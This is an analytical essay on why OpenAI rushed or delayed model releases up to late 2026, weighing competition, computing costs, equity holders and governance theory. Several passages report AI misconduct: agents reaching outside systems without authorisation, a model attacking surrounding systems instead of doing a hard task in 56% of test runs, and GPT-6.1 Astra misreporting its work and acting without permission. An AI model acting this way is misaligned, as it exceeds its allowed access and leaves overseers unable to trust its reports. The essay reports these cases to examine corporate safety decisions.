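The cases remain at an early stage, and no court is known to have ruled on whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o adequately. *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that a San Francisco judge brought 13 of them together on 30 January 2026 so that they could share evidence and legal rulings. By July there were about two dozen, and lawyers expected 50 or more and a process that could last years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026).

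In some of the cases, a court may never need to rule on how long OpenAI spent on testing. Survivors and victims' families are suing in a Florida federal court over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, which they say ChatGPT helped the gunman plan. OpenAI argued there in October that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). If the judge accepts that ChatGPT is not a product, the product-liability claims there will fail regardless of how much testing OpenAI did.

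## What explains the releases and the delays

OpenAI rushed some of its tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date, but it has also held models back for months, and in 2026 it twice stopped training its best models. Any explanation of why it rushed also has to fit these delays.

### What OpenAI held back

| Case | Length | Reason OpenAI gave | Who decided | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Nine months, in four stages | Others might use it to mass-produce fake news and spam | OpenAI named nobody | No lost sales, since OpenAI had no products |
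| GPT-4, 2022–2023 | About six months | Testing and safety training | OpenAI, with Microsoft on the joint review board | Later sales |
| Open-weight model, 2025 | About three weeks, to 5 August | More safety tests, because nobody can recall published weights | Altman announced it | Little revenue |
| Training pause, summer 2026 | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Tighter security and monitoring | OpenAI named nobody | Slower research |
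| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Several weeks, then limited access | Critical cyber capability | OpenAI named nobody | Some legitimate security work |
| Training pause, September 2026 | 11 days | New safeguards | OpenAI named nobody | "Competitive", with no figure |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Permanent; a successor came seven weeks later | Less honest and less obedient than its predecessor | OpenAI; its head of safety systems explained why | An October launch |

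OpenAI seldom says who asked for a delay. The nonprofit's safety committee had formally requested two delays by May 2026. Of the cases in the table, only the open-weight model could be one of them, because the others came either before the committee had its authority or after May 2026. So OpenAI has probably delayed at least one other model without announcing it.

OpenAI's two longest release delays, for GPT-2 and GPT-4, came early in the period. The company published the full GPT-2 in November 2019, after saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It held back GPT-4 while staff were trying to bring in $100 million in revenue and Microsoft was deciding whether to invest another $10 billion. During that delay, it released ChatGPT for free, using an older model.

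Both training pauses in 2026 followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents reached outside systems without authorisation. During the first pause, OpenAI wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". It kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI told the White House voluntarily and may be the first leading laboratory to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

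OpenAI reported in September that Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In another test, the models were given a very hard task and could attack the systems around them instead of doing it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and because they compare two different models, they don't show how much of the improvement came from the extra weeks.

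OpenAI expected the limits on Astra to create "more friction than we ultimately intend". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the limits would stop some businesses and government agencies from using the model to find weaknesses in their own systems.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that OpenAI will give up a launch for safety. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help. But it was less honest about what it had done and went ahead with work without asking permission. Jain described a trade-off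 between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference, at a time when it was trying to win developers from Anthropic. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI had expected to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. By December OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $12 billion below its internal target. If shelving the model caused the entire shortfall, which is unlikely, it cost OpenAI about $1 billion a month in revenue. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve it, because companies do not want to buy an agent that misreports its own work.

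### Since October 2026

OpenAI had said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It resumed on 1 October after cutting the training systems off from the internet and fixing flaws its own tests had found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause had also covered staff's use of the most advanced models. On 22 October METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

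GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. The next day OpenAI published its account of how it manages risk. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the company acknowledged that demanding stronger evidence during training would slow its releases.

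Later that month, more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions told Axios about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), they said the models were better than anything on sale at mathematics, science and AI research, but harder to control, and that some might never be released. The companies were discussing whether to keep future models in-house or stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had announced a general halt, and OpenAI released another version of a GPT-6.2 model in ChatGPT the day before the report.

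On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control (quoted in News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Three days later, Brockman told staff to make revenue their main goal.

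The proposal is hard to apply as it stands. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that different laboratories' perplexity scores are hard to compare and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also did not specify who would enforce the limits.

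### Pressure from rivals

If competition determines how fast OpenAI releases models, the company should hurry when a rival is close and take its time when it is ahead. Its behaviour up to 2025 fits this pattern fairly well. It waited months to release GPT-4, when no other company had a popular chatbot. It rushed its testing of GPT-4o once Google and Anthropic were selling similar products, and Altman declared a "code red" when Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models.

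Commercial pressure explains the delays of 2026 less well. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, was earning more and growing faster, so the pressure on OpenAI to release quickly should have been at its highest. OpenAI may have been willing to wait partly because Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both called for a slowdown in September, which made it less likely that a pause by one company would hand the lead to the other.

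The pauses were also short. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, as Amodei pointed out in an essay that Mathur describes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If OpenAI was three months ahead or behind, an 11-day pause was about 12% of that gap. Competition did not prevent the pauses, but it may therefore have limited how long OpenAI was willing to stop.

### The cost of computing

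The cost of computing explains OpenAI's general direction, including its search for investors and customers, better than it explains the date of any launch. As that cost grew, we would expect OpenAI to have become steadily less willing to delay releases. GPT-4o got less outside testing time than GPT-4, which is consistent with that.

The cost of computing makes each delay more expensive, but OpenAI can still choose to accept that expense. Its computing bill grew throughout 2025, yet METR had more time with GPT-5 that year than it had been given with o1-preview. The bill was larger than ever in 2026, when OpenAI shelved a finished model.

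### Staff and investors who gain from growth

People who hold shares or claims on profits can be expected to resist anything that lowers the value of those holdings, especially when they are about to sell. The employee revolt of November 2023 is the best example, because employees had a share sale under way when the board dismissed Altman. Investors also used their funding as leverage to get the profit caps removed.

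Commercial pressure does not easily explain the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI was seeking tens of billions of dollars that autumn and had every reason to impress investors, yet shareholders and staff did not publicly revolt. Both groups had less to lose than in 2023, since OpenAI could sell the next version within weeks. They could also lose money if a released model caused another incident. Equity gives its holders a reason to prevent harm that people will notice and blame on OpenAI, but much less reason to prevent harm that is slow or hard to trace.

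Not all employees follow their financial interest, either. Some complained anonymously about the GPT-4o tests while they presumably held claims on OpenAI's profits, and in 2026 employees told Axios they were worried about the newest models.

### Leaders' own choices

If leadership matters most, OpenAI's decisions should change when its leaders do, and different leaders should act differently under the same pressure. This is hard to check because Altman has run OpenAI almost without a break since 2019. He was in charge both when OpenAI delayed GPT-4's release and when it rushed GPT-4o's tests, so his character alone cannot explain the difference.

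He and his colleagues still had choices. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the company's own standard, and it cited no law or contract that prevented the release. Managers who cared only about sales might have released the model with a warning. He and his colleagues had also chosen to speed up in response to Google's progress in 2025, though no contract required it.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI delayed releases out of conscience or fear of the consequences. Each delay in 2026 came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Florida was already suing the company. By November, OpenAI also faced political pressure over how outsiders would check its work. According to ITPro, OpenAI said its agreements with outside evaluators helped it meet commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact AI companies had signed with President Trump.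 The delay of GPT-4 is better evidence of voluntary caution because it came before any such incident or lawsuit, but OpenAI had no close rival at the time.

### Hurrying to be first and hurrying to sell

A company may hurry because it expects the leading developer to take most of the market, so it wants the best model first, even if it has no customers. It may also hurry because it needs sales to pay its bills, and it would then want something to sell this year whether or not it had rivals.

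GPT-3, which OpenAI began selling in 2020, is the clearest case of a release driven by the need for revenue. No competitor was selling anything comparable, but OpenAI had to show that its technology could earn money before it could raise more. The ChatGPT subscription of February 2023 is a similar case, since Altman was planning it before Google announced Bard.

The free version of ChatGPT is weak evidence that rivalry, rather than the need for revenue, drove releases. It brought in no revenue, so OpenAI had some other reason to release it, but that may have been either to get ahead of others or simply to learn from users. The code red is better evidence of rivalry, because Altman put keeping users ahead of short-term revenue. Rivalry, the need for revenue, or both could explain the launches of GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI had both close rivals and large bills.

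A rough formula shows why the difference matters for safety. A delay of *n* weeks costs a developer about

*n* × (*r* + *q* × *W*),

where *r* is the income it loses each week, *q* is the added chance each week that a rival overtakes it for good, and *W* is the value of winning. With an *r* of $250 million, a *q* of 0.1% and a *W* of $1 trillion, each week costs $1.25 billion and six weeks cost $7.5 billion. If rivals stop at the same time, *q* falls to zero and six weeks cost $1.5 billion. These numbers are illustrative, but they show what common standards could achieve. An agreement among developers would remove most of the cost of waiting for a company that fears losing the race, but would do much less for one that simply needs the money.

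OpenAI's case for common standards rests on *q*. It said that pausing in September had hurt its competitive position, and that it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories met comparable standards. Yet it also denies that AI has to be winner-take-all. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quotes Altman and Brockman rejecting "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner". Altman had given a similar reason for ending the profit caps. If they believe this, *W* is fairly small and the need for revenue explains more of the remaining pressure.

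Stopping training and withholding a finished model also harm OpenAI in different ways. A training pause does the most harm if being first matters. It may even help sales for a while, because OpenAI was short of capacity and could use some of the idle chips to serve customers, though it has not said whether it did. Withholding a model loses revenue, but researchers can still use the model to build the next one. In 2026 OpenAI did both, so neither the desire to be first nor the desire for revenue was strong enough to rule out a short delay.

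The unreleased models that Axios described could provide a sharper test of whether revenue decides OpenAI's releases. A company that mainly wants to be first could keep its best model in-house for years and use it for research. OpenAI expects customers to fund three-quarters of its spending to 2030, so it could do this only if older models kept selling or investors paid more. If it withholds a profitable model for a year while rivals sell similar ones, that will be strong evidence that revenue does not decide its releases.

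### The "amoral drift" argument

Some scholars think companies with social aims tend to abandon those aims, whatever their founders intend. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called this "amoral drift" in 2017. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, sets out their reasoning and applies it to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Hart and Zingales had public companies in mind. A bidder offers a high price for a company because the company could make larger profits by polluting. Many shareholders would rather keep it clean, but each owns too few shares to decide the result. A shareholder who would pay $10,000 to prevent the pollution, but has a one-in-100,000 chance of casting the deciding vote, gets an expected benefit of ten cents from turning down the bidder's price, so they sell. Directors who foresee this have the company pollute before any bid,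 to raise the share price and keep control.

This mechanism does not fit OpenAI, which has no scattered public shareholders and whose nonprofit can refuse any bid for control. The chapter focuses instead on "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own a claim on future profits and also provide something the company cannot replace. Start-ups pay them partly in equity because cash is short. An ordinary shareholder who disagrees with the board can only sell, but researchers or a cloud provider can halt the company by leaving. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

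On this view, OpenAI protected its directors from investors by denying investors a vote, but it didn't protect them from its staff and Microsoft. It had given both valuable claims, and together they defeated the board in November 2023. The chapter concludes that becoming a public benefit corporation would probably not have helped, and that nonprofit control probably made things worse by separating the directors from the people they depended on. It acknowledges that its account of those events is speculative.

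If cautious employees are more likely to resign, their departures can also make OpenAI more commercial, even when nobody who stays changes their mind. Some of the people most worried about safety left the company, including the founders of Anthropic and, later, Jan Leike.

One objection is Milton Friedman's 1970 argument that companies should pursue profit, which would leave governments to deal with the harm. Hart and Zingales reply that regulation misses some harms and that preventing damage is often cheaper than repairing it. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor who was the first to apply the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, doubts that better boards are the remedy. *Avoiding AI catastrophe is 'beyond corporate governance'* (Hinks, 2023) reports his argument that corporate governance cannot handle catastrophic AI risk and that governments must take on the task.

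Other evidence suggests that drift is avoidable. Foundations control many European companies, including Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. Research by Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen, cited in the chapter, found that such companies tend to do fairly well financially and that foundation ownership can help preserve a mission. It seems to work best when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the company's managers and think of themselves as its owners. OpenAI does poorly on both counts, since nine of the foundation's eleven directors sit on the company's board and its chair calls the foundation a grantmaking organisation. Established foundation-owned companies also don't usually need to raise tens of billions of dollars from outsiders every year.

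The theory also assumes that the founders started with a social commitment that they could later lose. The chapter raises the question of whether OpenAI's founders were ever fully committed to safety. Brockman's private notes from 2017 suggest mixed motives. If so, OpenAI's later behaviour partly reflects its founders' original motives.

The argument predicts a company's long-term direction rather than every decision, so the delays of 2026 do not refute it, but it is also hard to test. It explains well why the board lost in 2023, when staff and Microsoft could both carry out their threats. It explains ordinary launch dates less well, because staff have not threatened to leave in large numbers over them.

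### Anthropic, Google and the limits of one case

Between 2019 and 2026, OpenAI gained strong rivals, a huge computing bill, richer staff and more investors. Because these pressures grew together, it is impossible to tell from the company's history how much each contributed. Nobody can know what OpenAI would have done if it had kept its profit caps or raised less money. The known delays are also a small and uneven sample, because the company chooses which ones to announce, and its own explanation is usually the only one available.

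Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic helps separate the effects of legal structure from those of competition. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and was never controlled by a charity. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust was to elect three of its five directors, and the trustees appoint one another for one-year terms. One weakness described in the Harvard chapter is that, according to Anthropic's legal advisers, only the company and large shareholders can sue the trustees, and neither is likely to complain about a strategy that is unsafe but profitable.

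Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It loosened this commitment in February 2026, citing the danger of one developer stopping while others continued. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had adopted a similar exception for rivals' releases in 2025. The two companies have different legal structures, but both made exceptions for competition, which suggests that competition matters more than whether a charity is in charge.

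Yet Anthropic also slowed down after its shares began trading. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him describing "costly delays". The postponement was six weeks, almost four times as long as OpenAI's September pause, and he said no security incident had prompted it. If that is true, it is better evidence of voluntary caution than anything OpenAI did in 2026. Anthropic could afford the delay more easily, because it was earning more than OpenAI and losing far less.

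OpenAI and Anthropic may behave alike because they influence each other, which makes the comparison between them imperfect. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, both companies recruit from the same small group of researchers, and both have given equity to staff and to suppliers of computing.

By 2021, Google had built a conversational model called LaMDA but had not released it to the general public. Its caution was partly commercial, because an unreliable chatbot might have damaged its search business. Google announced Bard, which it built on LaMDA, ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google can pay for its AI research from its own profits and did not need new investors or chatbot revenue, so it most likely hurried because a rival had appeared.
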